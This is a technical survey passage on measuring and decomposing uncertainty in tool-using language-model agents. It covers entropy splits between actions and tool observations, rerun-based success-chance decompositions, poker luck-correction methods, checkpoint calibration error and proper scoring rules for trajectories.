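Adding the tool's entropy to the answer's clearly helped on the Iris questions, but the tool's entropy alone did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.806 against 0.845 for the sum. The design of the test explains much of the tool's strong result. If the classifier had always been right when it wasn't guessing, and the model had always copied it, knowing which questions the classifier guessed on would have given an AUROC of 0.875. With only 120 test questions, the gap between the tool alone and the sum could also be due to chance. The diabetes questions are better evidence for the sum, which beat either part by more than 12 points with this model, but with Mistral-7B the sum scored 0.782 and the tool alone 0.781.

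The full formula did worse than the shortcut because the researchers had to estimate the subtracted terms by training small networks on samples from only 30 questions. The sum helped less with retrieval, probably because the models could answer some questions from memory and had to reason further about the retrieved passage. With Mistral-7B, the entropy of the answer alone reached 0.711, better than either version of the sum.

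The method also had access to the exact probabilities from which the classifier's output was drawn. Most tools that agents use, including web search, don't provide these. An evaluator can estimate the entropy of timeouts and other visible faults from the tool's record. For the content of a page, the only general way is to repeat the call at different times and see how much the results vary. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy also expect the shortcut to get worse over several rounds of tool calls, as errors from early rounds accumulate.

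### From one call to a whole trajectory

Oh and colleagues extend the addition to trajectories of any length. Write $A_i$ for the agent's action on turn $i$, $O_i$ for the observation that follows, and $E_i$ for the state of the environment, which includes the record of the run so far and the contents of any database. The chain rule for entropy gives

$$H(\text{trajectory}) = H(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \bigl[\, \underbrace{H(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1})}_{\text{action}} + \underbrace{H(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)}_{\text{observation}} \,\bigr]$$

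where $H(E_0, O_0)$ is the uncertainty about the task and the user's opening request. The action terms belong to the model and the observation terms to its tools and users, so this looks like the split that an evaluator would want. But unlike the formula for a single call, it subtracts nothing. It gives the entropy of everything that happens in the run, which is at least as large as the entropy of the result and can be far larger.

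The action terms come from the model's token probabilities, where the provider supplies them. Observations come from systems whose probabilities the agent usually can't see. Estimating those probabilities with the agent's own model mixes the tool's noise with the agent's uncertainty. Suppose an agent looks up an order and assigns equal probability to each of four possible statuses. Its uncertainty about the reply is two bits. The database always returns the stored status, so the observation term is zero, but using the agent's probabilities would wrongly count those two bits as tool noise.

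Oh and colleagues tested the substitute on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its tools are deterministic, so the test concerned the simulated customer's messages. The language model Kimi-K2.5 played the customer, using a prompt that the agent did not have. The researchers used the simulator's own token probabilities as the reference and compared them with those the agent's model assigned to the same messages. The two distributions clearly differed. A separate model, prompted to predict the next message as an impartial observer, often came closer to the reference. The reference itself overstates how much the messages vary between runs, because the runs used temperature zero, at which the simulator nearly always writes its most probable words.

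Their failure-prediction test, which gave the low AUROC values reported earlier, used only the action half of the formula, averaged over the run. With Kimi-K2.5 as the agent on retail tasks, the AUROC was 0.47 for both measures based on token probabilities and 0.52 for stated confidence. The measures predicted failure somewhat better with GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks, where AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.69. This was the only one of the four settings with a statistically significant relationship between uncertainty and failure. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on about 110 of the 114 telecom tasks, so its AUROC there is based on only about four failures. Each task had only one run.

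Part of the problem may be that every term in the formula is zero or positive, so the total can never fall. An agent that asks the customer two more questions therefore gets a higher total than one that guesses, even if the replies resolve its uncertainty. Averaging over turns removes the effect of length but still ignores what the agent learned. On telecom tasks, average action uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed runs than late in successful ones.

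Oh and colleagues sketch an alternative in which some turns lower the total. If an action gathers information and has a sound basis in the conversation, the method subtracts the mutual information between the reply and the user's original request. Using this method would require reliably classifying actions and estimating mutual information between pieces of text, both of which are hard.

### UProp and inherited uncertainty

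Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide an agent's uncertainty into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" parts. The names suggest a division between the model and its environment, but both parts concern the model's own decisions. Extrinsic uncertainty is what the current decision inherits from earlier ones. Writing $d_t$ for the decision at step $t$, the split is

$$H(d_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(d_t \mid d_1, \dots, d_{t-1}, x)}_{\text{intrinsic}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(d_t; d_i \mid d_{i+1}, \dots, d_{t-1}, x)}_{\text{extrinsic}}$$

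Duan and colleagues leave out observations because they explicitly assume a deterministic environment, in which the agent's decisions determine everything the tools return.

In one version of the museum search, the agent chooses at random between two queries, one of which always leads to the answer "five" and the other to "six". The query determines the answer, so the intrinsic part is zero and the extrinsic part is one bit. In another version, the agent always sends the same query, and the search engine returns either the current page or the old one with equal probability. The answer again varies by one bit, but the agent's earlier decisions don't vary, so the extrinsic part is zero. The formula therefore counts the tool's noise as intrinsic, the part that seems to belong most to the model. In practice, the method misses this noise because it samples several answers after a particular page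 has arrived, and those answers all agree.

#### How the estimator works

An exact calculation would have to explore every possible run. UProp instead samples ten possible decisions at each step and picks one at random to carry out, until the run ends. It repeats this to produce ten runs. A task with eight steps therefore needs about 800 sampled decisions, of which the agent carries out only 80.

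The intrinsic part at each step is the entropy of the sampled decisions, estimated from the probabilities the model gave them. For the part inherited from an earlier step, the method looks at how much the alternatives at that step differed from the decision the agent carried out. If $\delta_n$ is the difference for the $n$th of $N$ samples, measured by comparing the two texts, and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the estimate is

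$$-\ln \sum_{n=1}^{N} \varphi(\delta_n)^N$$

More varied alternatives give a higher value. This assumes that similar decisions at one step lead to similar probabilities at the next, which is doubtful for agents. In the two Django runs described earlier, "Let me search" and "Let me check" led to different patches, only one of which worked.

The estimate is also not an amount of information in the usual sense. If all ten samples are identical, the agent has no uncertainty to pass on, but the published formula gives about 6.9 instead of zero. This may not matter much for ranking runs, since the method also adjusts for their length, but it affects the paper's finding that inherited uncertainty dominates after the first few steps. The estimator adds a positive amount for every earlier step even when nothing varied, so some of the growth in inherited uncertainty comes from the formula itself.

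Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models on tasks in a Linux system and on questions that require several Wikipedia look-ups. UProp's average AUROC on the Linux tasks was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best simple method, which averages the entropy of each step. On StrategyQA, one set of the Wikipedia questions, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593.

Removing the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the model. This drop probably overstates the part's value, because what remained averaged 0.718, worse than the 0.748 from simply averaging the entropies, so the two methods must differ in other ways too. The gain of two to four points over the best simple method is a fairer estimate. It is evidence that earlier indecision helps to predict failure, but it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty came from tools.

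### Poor queries and noisy results

Even if an evaluator managed to measure the observation terms, assigning them to the environment would be questionable because the agent influences what it observes. Zhang and colleagues describe this entanglement of the model's errors with the environment's randomness in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*.

Such entanglement can arise even within a single search. Suppose an agent writes a precise query half of the time and a vague one the other half. The precise query always finds the museum's current page, while the vague one is equally likely to find the current page or the old copy. The choice of query has an entropy of one bit. The search result has an entropy of zero after a precise query and one bit after a vague one, for an average of half a bit. Under the chain rule, this half bit is observation uncertainty, but it would vanish if the agent always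 wrote the precise query or if the search engine always found the current page.

The entropy terms still add up correctly, but they show where the variation appeared, not which component could have prevented it. To compare two search engines, an evaluator can send the same queries to both. To compare two agents, the evaluator can keep the search engine and its index fixed and attribute any difference in the results to how the agents search. A single total for "tool uncertainty", measured with one agent and one tool, is not enough for either comparison.

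Noise in the everyday sense can also have zero entropy. Zhang and colleagues chose the shopping benchmark WebShop as their noisy environment because its search returns many irrelevant products. If a query returns the same irrelevant products every time, they make the agent's task harder, but the observation term is zero.

Another of their benchmarks, ALFWorld, is a simulated household in which every action has a determined result. A standard agent's confidence at the last step had an ECE of 0.31 on ALFWorld, so serious miscalibration can arise without randomness in the environment. The ECE on WebShop was 0.34, but the difference can't be attributed to noise because the tasks also differ in difficulty. The agent succeeded on 64% of the ALFWorld tasks and only 29% of the WebShop ones.

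### When high entropy is harmless

Oh and colleagues also object that the entropy of an agent's next action can be high either because the agent doesn't know what to do or because several actions would work equally well. Grouping actions by meaning helps when the actions are two wordings of the same request, but not when the agent could reasonably check either the order or the refund policy first.

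Suppose a search tool times out at random on 10% of calls, and either of two queries would find the right page. One agent chooses between the queries at random and retries once after a timeout. Another always sends the same query and gives up if the call times out.

| | Varies its query and retries | Sends one query and gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the actions | 1 bit | 0 |
| Entropy of the tool's outputs | 0.516 bits | 0.469 bits |
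| Total | 1.516 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Chance of failure | 1% | 10% |

The agent with three times the entropy fails a tenth as often. The retry increases the tool's share of the entropy, because the tool's output can vary again on the second call. So entropy isn't a probability of failure, and halving it doesn't halve the risk of failure.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using the agent's own samples to tell the sources of uncertainty apart. They treat disagreement among sampled plans as a sign of faulty reasoning, and agreement at low confidence as a sign that the task itself is hard. In the example, the agent that varies its query would look like the one with faulty reasoning.

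An evaluator can fit a curve that converts entropy into an observed success rate, but the curve will depend on how many valid routes the tasks offer and how reliable the tools are. The evaluator can avoid this conversion by splitting the chance of success itself, step by step.

### Applying single-answer methods to whole runs

Most methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty were designed for single answers. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested how well these methods transfer to agents that use tools. It ran five models on four sets of tasks: the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, and the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark. The methods used token probabilities, the model's assessment of its own finished run, or agreement between that run and three more runs of the same task. Like Oh and colleagues, Bouchard and Chauhan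 did not measure observation uncertainty.

The table shows how well each kind of score predicted success, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task set. The averages use the best variant of the score for each combination.

| Score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC of the best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement on the kinds of action taken | Three more runs | 0.71 |
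| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs | 0.60 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | Three more runs and three judge calls | 0.69 |

Choosing the best variant after seeing the results makes these averages too favourable, especially for token probabilities, which had the most variants. On τ²-bench, no single way of combining token probabilities across turns averaged more than 0.53. Of the 240 token-probability results in the main comparison, 91 were below 0.5, though only 21 were low enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

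The method of combining turns can matter more than the probabilities themselves. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan averaged the probability of each action's text over the turns and got an AUROC of 0.725. Using only the first turn's probability from the same runs gave 0.228, so runs with more confident openings were more likely to fail. The chain rule doesn't determine which method to use, because adding log-probabilities gives the probability of a trajectory, not the probability that the trajectory succeeds.

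Token probabilities were also far from calibrated. With GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks, the typical probability per token, treated as a confidence score, had an ECE of 0.83. The model nearly always gave its next token a high probability, but it completed only 11% of the tasks. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.05 on the same runs.

Bouchard and Chauhan also adapted an earlier method that gives more weight to some turns, for instance when an observation is far in meaning from the action that produced it. Their versions averaged about 0.43 on τ²-bench, which is below chance, so taking the observations into account did not make the token probabilities useful there. Because they changed the method to suit their data, this result is weak evidence against the original method.

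#### What agreement between runs measures

Agreement did best on average, but it can't distinguish an agent that reliably succeeds from one that reliably fails. On τ²-bench, the judge rated 95% of pairs of successful runs as equivalent, compared with 40% of pairs of failed runs. Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts at 31 of the 50 airline tasks, yet its actions agreed slightly more on those tasks than on the ones it sometimes solved. For this model, one agreement score, the overlap in the kinds of action used, had an AUROC of 0.22. GPT-4o-mini failed so often on telecom tasks that most comparisons were between two failed runs, and the judge's agreement score had an AUROC of 0.34.

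A new run also includes a new conversation with the simulated customer, so, as Bouchard and Chauhan point out, agreement measures the variability of the agent and the customer together. They kept the simulator at temperature zero to limit its variation, but its replies still change when the agent's messages do. The simulator may also cause some failures, which puts errors into the success labels that every score is meant to predict.

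To isolate the agent, the researchers took GPT-4o-mini's recorded airline runs, held the conversation fixed at each turn, and sampled only the next action, five times. The best AUROC was 0.588, compared with a best of 0.647 from complete new runs. They suggest that the later course of a run adds information that a single next action lacks. That is plausible, but this model succeeded on only 12 of the 50 tasks, and the 95% interval for the 0.647 figure runs from 0.46 to 0.81, so the comparison can't show that either approach is better.

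The τ²-bench results don't show how these scores behave when tools are unreliable, because the tools there return the same output for the same database. Agreement could separate environment noise from model uncertainty if the evaluator sampled new runs both in a frozen environment and in redrawn ones. Suppose a task succeeds 90% of the time in good conditions and 50% in bad ones, and both are equally common. Across redrawn environments, the success rate is 70% and the entropy of the outcome is 0.88 bits. Within a frozen environment, the entropy averages 0.73 bits. The difference, 0.15 bits, is the environment's contribution to uncertainty about the outcome. Calculating it requires no token probabilities or model of the tool, but it requires many runs of the same task, since two or three are too few to estimate entropy.

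## Following the chance of success through a trajectory

An agent's chance of success may rise during a run when the agent picks a good plan and fall when a tool returns an error. The sizes of these changes show how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the agent's actions and how much from the tools' replies, measured in the same units as the Brier score.

Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$. The chance of success at that point is

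$$q_t = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the chance of success, $q_t$, as the share of attempts that would succeed if the same agent completed the run many times from the same point in the same kind of environment. It is a property of the agent and its environment and does not depend on the agent's stated confidence. An agent that knew $q_t$ could do no better than to state it as its confidence.

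Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success when it starts. It picks one of two plans with equal probability. The first has an 80% chance of success and the second has 40%. It then calls a tool, which works 80% of the time. If the tool works, the chance of success rises to 95% with the first plan or 45% with the second. If the tool fails, the chance falls to 20% with either plan.

| Point in the run | Chance of success | Average squared change |
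|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | |
| After the agent picks a plan | 80% or 40% | 0.04 |
| After the tool replies | 95%, 45% or 20% | 0.05 |
| After the grader's verdict | 100% or 0% | 0.15 |

Picking a plan raises or lowers the chance of success by 20 points, a squared change of 0.04. With the first plan, the tool's reply raises the chance by 15 points in 80% of cases and lowers it by 60 points in the rest, for an average squared change of 0.09. With the second plan the average squared change is 0.01, so the average across the two plans is 0.05. These two parts and the third, 0.15, add up to 0.24, the variance of an outcome with a 60% success rate.

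This always works, because the current chance is the average of the chances that could follow it. Each change therefore averages zero whatever happened before, and the changes at different steps are uncorrelated. If $A_t$ is the change at the agent's $t$-th action, $B_t$ the change at the observation that follows, and $q_T$ the chance after the last observation, then for a single task

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[A_t^2]}_{\text{actions}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[B_t^2]}_{\text{observations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q_T(1-q_T)]}_{\text{remaining}}$$

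When tasks in a group start with different chances of success, the variance of those starting chances is a fourth part. It corresponds to the ignorance part in the paired-run design.

The parts also give the best possible Brier score at each point. An agent that always stated the correct chance would score 0.24 at the start, 0.20 after picking its plan and 0.15 after the tool's reply.

The action part measures how much the agent's choices vary, not whether they are good. An agent that always picked the second plan would have an action part of zero, even though it would succeed only 40% of the time.

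The remaining part covers whatever the last observation left open, including the agent's final answer. *Divergent Paths* (2026) measured how much the final answer varies on AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated medical consultations. For each model, the researchers took 200 recorded runs from cases that the model sometimes got right, and had it write the final diagnosis ten more times per run. The diagnoses were mostly but not always the same, so even a perfect predictor that saw the whole consultation could reach an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95. The remaining part also includes silent faults. If the museum's old page looks exactly like a current one, reading it doesn't change the chance of success given what the agent has seen, and the uncertainty lasts until the grader checks the answer.

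### Estimating the chance with reruns

The direct way to estimate $q_t$ is to save a checkpoint and finish the run from it several times. Raghu and colleagues did this for 100 runs that had reached a seven-step limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They generated up to ten continuations per run and kept the 87 runs with at least five usable ones. The average chance of success was 24%, but about two thirds of the runs never succeeded, while 23% succeeded in more than half of their continuations.

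Chance errors in these estimates inflate the squared changes, as they do when each state has too few repeats. In the worked example, with ten reruns from the start and ten after the plan, the estimate of the action part would average 0.084 instead of 0.04.

Counting pairs avoids the bias here too, because the expected squared change between two points equals the increase in the average of $q_t^2$. For each run, $q_t^2$ is the chance that two continuations from the same point both succeed. In the example, both continuations succeed in 36% of pairs from the start, 40% after the plan and 45% after the tool's reply. At the end the outcome is fixed, so the figure is the success rate, 60%. The differences are again 0.04, 0.05 and 0.15. The original run can serve as one member of each pair, so one rerun per checkpoint is enough if the evaluator averages over many runs.

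Rerunning from checkpoints still takes a lot of compute. A run of 20 steps has about 40 checkpoints, one after each action and one after each observation, and the average rerun repeats half of the run. The reruns therefore take about 20 times as much compute as the original run. An evaluator interested in only one doubtful tool can save checkpoints only immediately before and after its calls.

Each checkpoint has to include both the environment and the agent's context. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves the file system and the matching conversation after every turn. It stores only what changed during the turn, and each rerun writes to its own copy. In *Planarian* (2026), full snapshots had ten times the overhead of incremental checkpoints, although waiting for the language model hid most of it.

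The simulated household ALFWorld has no general way to save its state, so *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) resets the task and replays the recorded actions. This would be unreliable with tools that fail at random. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) restores whole containers, including the browser's memory, and compares observations from before and after the restore. Its researchers caution that matching observations don't guarantee the same future when the agent depends on outside services.

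### When an observation reveals an old fact

The main limit of this split is that an observation can change the chance of success even when nothing random has happened. Suppose the tool in the example fails because a file is missing, and the file was already missing from 20% of the machines before the agent started. The chance still drops to 20% when the agent finds out, so the observation part is still 0.05, even though the agent has only learned a fact and the tool added no noise. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) formalizes an observation as depending on both the agent's action and the current state of the environment, and here that state was fixed from the start.

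To tell learning from noise, the evaluator can restore the state just before the query and send the same query again. A missing file will still be missing, while a random timeout usually won't recur. Suppose the tool fails on 20% of queries. Two queries from the same state will both fail 20% of the time if every failure is a missing file, but 4% of the time if every failure is random.

Most tools will fall in between. Suppose the file is missing on 10% of machines, and on the others the tool fails at random on one query in nine. The failure rate is still 20%, and both queries fail 11.1% of the time. If $f$ is the failure rate and $g$ the share of pairs in which both queries fail, the share of the observation part due to learning is

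$$\frac{g - f^2}{f - f^2} = \frac{0.111 - 0.04}{0.20 - 0.04} = 0.44$$

So about 0.022 of the 0.05 is learning and 0.028 is noise. This formula works only if the two kinds of failure do equal harm. If they don't, or if the tool can return many replies, the evaluator can estimate how much each of the two replies changes the chance of success and multiply the changes. The average product is the learning part.

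The result depends on how soon the evaluator repeats the query. An hour-long outage looks like a fixed fact if the evaluator sends two queries a minute apart, but like noise if the queries are on different days. Repeating the query also can't reveal a silent fault that never varies, such as a search that always returns the museum's old page.

Reruns from an exact snapshot also keep facts that the agent hasn't discovered yet. If the file is missing, every rerun will fail to find it, so the estimated chance of success is already low before the agent looks. If missing files cause all the failures, an evaluator using these reruns would attribute 0.04 to differences between machines, 0.05 to the choice of plan and nothing to the observation. These still add up to 0.24 with the remaining 0.15. To estimate the chance given only what the agent has seen, the evaluator must redraw the hidden facts,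 for instance by rerunning the same steps on other machines that have looked identical so far.

### Luck and skill in games

Researchers in reinforcement learning and poker have used the same idea to separate luck from skill. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary player called nature. They show that the total reward of a run is the average reward plus the effects of the agent's actions (skill) and the effects of nature's moves (luck). For a run whose only reward is success at the end, these effects are the changes $A_t$ and $B_t$. Calculating the luck requires the probabilities of nature's moves, which are usually unknown, so they train a model to approximate them.

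In poker the evaluator knows these probabilities, because the deck is fixed. *AIVAT* (2016) presents a method that subtracts an estimate of luck from the results. The correction averages zero, so it doesn't bias the score. In the paper's experiments it cut the standard deviation to about a third, so about a tenth as many hands gave the same precision. Evaluations of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus used the method, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). *PokerSkill* (2026) applied it to language models and reports that 5,000 corrected hands were as precise as about 150,000 uncorrected ones.

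The gain would be much smaller for the agent in the worked example. Subtracting the effect of the tool's reply from each outcome would reduce the variance from 0.24 to 0.19, so the evaluator would need about a fifth fewer runs. The correction also requires an accurate fault rate. If the evaluator assumed that the tool fails 10% of the time when it fails 20%, the corrected success rate would be 65% instead of 60%. The correction is therefore worth using only where the evaluator controls the faults or has a long record of them.

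Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, measure chance differently, by how much the average result would vary with the cards if the players played the same deal many times. In 150,000 hands against DeepStack, the cards alone typically explained less than 2% of the variance in profit per hand. They warn that this figure does not measure how much luck is in the game. Most of the variance came from the players' own random choices and from how those choices combined with the cards.

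Averaged over its two plans, the agent succeeds 70% of the time when the tool works and 20% when the tool fails, so the same calculation gives 0.04 for the tool. The step-by-step split gave 0.05. The extra 0.01 arises because a tool failure lowers the first plan's chance of success by 75 points and the second's by only 25. Following the chance of success through time attributes such combined effects to the later event, so the observation part partly reflects the agent's earlier choice of plan.

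Holding luck constant helps when comparing two actions. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models to predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same environmental randomness. They use the predicted result as the baseline for judging the real action. This works best when the effect of an action is easier to predict than the environment itself, as it might be when an agent chooses between two queries during the same outage.

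### Why step confidences do not multiply

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step avoids expensive reruns, but it can misestimate the chance that the whole run succeeds when one event can make several steps fail. Suppose a run has ten steps, all of which must succeed. There is a 10% chance of an outage that makes every step fail, and without an outage each step independently succeeds 98% of the time. Each step then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.98, or 88.2%, of runs, so an agent that states 88.2% at every step is calibrated on each one. But the product of the ten confidences is about 0.28, while the true success rate is 0.9 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.74. The product is too low because it counts the risk of an outage ten times, although an outage can happen only once in a run.

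The correct factors are each step's success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded. The first is 88.2%. The other nine are 98%, because a successful first step rules out the outage. The product of all ten is 74%.

Lin and colleagues prove that even when the estimated chance of success is calibrated at every step, the product of those estimates can be too high or too low. Suppose two steps depend on the same coin flip, so that each succeeds half the time and the product is 25%. If both steps need heads, the true success rate is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. The step rates are the same in both cases, so the overall success rate cannot be determined from them alone.

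Their general result gives the size of the error. Let $p_k$ be the success rate of step $k$ over all runs, $r_k$ its success rate when all earlier steps have succeeded, and $R_k$ the chance that the first $k$ steps all succeed. For a run of $T$ steps,

$$R_T - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \sum_{k=2}^{T} \Bigl(\prod_{t<k} r_t\Bigr)(r_k - p_k)\Bigl(\prod_{t>k} p_t\Bigr)$$

Each term is the error from using the overall rate at one step where the conditional rate belongs. The gap at each step depends on $\rho_k$, the correlation between success at that step and success at all the earlier ones:

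$$r_k - p_k = \rho_k \sqrt{\Bigl(\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1\Bigr)\,p_k\,(1-p_k)}$$

The term in large brackets grows as a clean record becomes rarer, so even a weak correlation can matter in a long run. In the outage example, the correlation between the first two steps is 0.83 and every gap is 9.8 points. The nine gaps add up to an upper limit of 0.88 on the error, about twice the real error of 0.45. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is of little use for long runs.

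The result also assumes that a failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of agents that retry. We could instead count a step as successful whenever the run can still succeed afterwards. Multiplying the conditional rates would then be right by definition, but nobody could observe these labels during the run.

#### Dependence between steps in ALFWorld

Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld to measure the dependence, where the model Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 household tasks. Each attempt had up to 50 steps. The benchmark's built-in planner calculates how many steps remain to the goal, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number.

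| | All steps correct, measured | Product of step rates |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 steps | 62% | 49% |
| First 50 steps | 27% | 14% |

Some of this dependence could arise because some tasks are harder than others, so the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same task. The correlation between a step and the steps before it fell from 0.079 over all attempts to 0.035 within tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.067. When a step counted as correct only if it made progress, the within-task correlation was 0.40. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two within-task figures were 0.02, which could be chance, and 0.27. The strength of the dependence therefore varies greatly with the definition of a correct step. ALFWorld has no random tool faults, so these figures leave out any dependence that a shared outage would add.

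Errors in the individual confidences may be a bigger problem in practice than dependence. In another test, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. The ECE was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product of the confidences over the chain. In the only condition where they found any dependence between answers, overconfidence affected the product about ten times as much as dependence did.

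### Calibration at checkpoints

An evaluator can avoid multiplication by asking the agent at every step for its chance of completing the whole task. Lin and colleagues propose a score for these reports, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). They pair the confidence at each checkpoint with the run's final outcome, pool the pairs from all runs and steps, and calculate the ECE in the usual way.

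They tested it with Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions, with a limit of six steps. The TC-ECE across the 954 checkpoints was 0.125, but the published gaps and success rates show that pooling them had hidden two larger errors in opposite directions.

| | First step | Sixth step |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that got this far | 300 | 15 |
| Average confidence in final success | 49% | 45% |
| Success rate of these runs | 66% | 13% |
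| Gap | 17 points underconfident | 32 points overconfident |

The agent's average confidence hardly changed, while the success rate of the runs still going fell by more than 50 points. Easy questions finish early, so a run that needs a sixth step is less likely to succeed, and the agent seems to have made little use of this information. Recalibrating with a single curve for all steps cut the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

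The same deterioration appeared in all four of their tests. The table shows confidence minus success rate in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Test | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 | +29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25 | +61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 | +83 |

The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 checkpoints. On ALFWorld, the agents made the opposite error when judging single steps, with confidence that was too low throughout. Good calibration on one question is therefore no evidence of good calibration on the other.

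Mistakes often came early and with high confidence. When Qwen3.5-9B made its first error on ALFWorld, about a third of the way through the run, its average confidence in that action was 86%. In 60% of the runs with an error, the model later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of these runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that undoing the damage used up the steps the agent needed. An agent tracking its chance of success would have to account for the lost steps even after a full recovery.

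Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap at each step, with its sign and the number of runs. The ECE of the worst step is a poor substitute because it can be high even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. When they simulated such a forecaster on the same HotpotQA checkpoints, its worst step typically had an ECE 2.2 times the pooled value, only because few runs reach the late steps. The real agent's ratio was similar, at 2.3. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole runs, since all the checkpoints in a run share one outcome.

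They also compare each agent with a simple forecast that uses only the step number. On ALFWorld, this forecast had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the agents' stated confidence. Recalibrating Llama's confidence brought its TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by turning it into a nearly constant forecast of 11%. The comparison is fair only if the simple forecast does not use the run's final length, which is unknown while the run is in progress.

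### Scoring the probability at every step

A low TC-ECE at every step would not show that an agent was tracking its chance of success. In the worked example, an agent that states 60% at all three points is also perfectly calibrated. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the correct probability gets the best expected score. The Brier score and the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, are both strictly proper for a single forecast.

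Raghu and colleagues extend this to a whole run. They score the confidence $c_t$ at each step against the final outcome and add up the results:

$$\text{trajectory proper score} = \sum_{t} w_t\, S(c_t, Y)$$

Here $S$ is any strictly proper score and the $w_t$ are positive weights chosen in advance. At each step, $q_t$ has the best expected score whatever came before, so the only way to get the best expected total is to report $q_t$ at every step. This holds even though all the steps share one outcome. Their usual weights favour early steps, where a warning is most useful. For three reports, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With squared error, where lower is better, the agent that always states 60% scores 0.240 and the one that states the correct chances scores 0.212.

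Many studies instead reduce a run's confidences to one number and score that. Raghu and colleagues show with small examples that this can reward the wrong reports. Suppose the chance of success is 50% at the first step, then rises to 70% or falls to 30% with equal probability.

| Number that the evaluator scores | Reports that do at least as well as the correct ones | Their Brier score | Brier score of the correct reports |
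|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 50%, then 90% or 10% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Lowest confidence | 100%, then 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Last confidence | Anything, then 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Under the first two rules, an agent gets a better score by exaggerating. Under the third, its early reports don't affect its score, even though those are the ones that could have prevented a failure.

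AUROC has a different weakness, since it ignores the size of the probabilities. Raghu and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B on 201 completed runs of τ²-bench. Its confidence was nearly always 90%, 95% or 100%, but it succeeded in only 44% of the runs. Recalibration replaced those three values with 33%, 34% and 47%. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the log score improved by 5.67. Much of that improvement came from the log score's heavy penalty for confident failures. The researchers replaced 100% with 99.9999%, so each failure at that confidence received a penalty of 13.8. Squared error improved from 0.54 to 0.24. A constant forecast of the average success rate scored 0.25, so even after recalibration the agent's confidence contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

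#### Runs that stop before an outcome

Runs that reach a step limit have no outcome to score if the question is whether the agent would eventually have succeeded. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, 145 of the 308 usable runs stopped at the 30-step limit, and they were about three times as long as the completed ones. Leaving them out would probably remove the hardest runs. Raghu and colleagues instead score each stopped run as a mixture of success and failure, weighted by its chance of success at the point where it stopped. They tested this method with the HotpotQA reruns. Assuming that every stopped run would have failed made the log score look better by 0.105, because the recalibrated confidences were mostly low and runs that would have recovered were counted as failures.

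None of this is necessary if the event is success within the limit, because a run stopped at the limit then counts as a failure. The choice of event also affects how to count tool faults. Of 278 runs on τ²-bench, 70 ended in a tool error, and Raghu and colleagues excluded them because they had no final verdict and had not stopped at a fixed limit. If the event is system success, these runs count as failures, and including them would lower the success rate from 44% to 33%. An agent that stated 44% throughout would then be 11 points overconfident.

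## Testing confidence with injected tool faults

An evaluator who splits an agent's uncertainty between the model and its tools usually cannot check the result, because the tools' share of the variation in a real environment is unknown. Lin and colleagues describe tool noise as external to the model and argue that introspection on the model cannot estimate it. Injecting faults provides a check. If a tester breaks the search tool in 20% of runs, the environment's share can be derived from that rate, and a method that gives a very different share is wrong. The same runs also show whether the agent's confidence responds appropriately to unreliable tools.

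### Setting up the test

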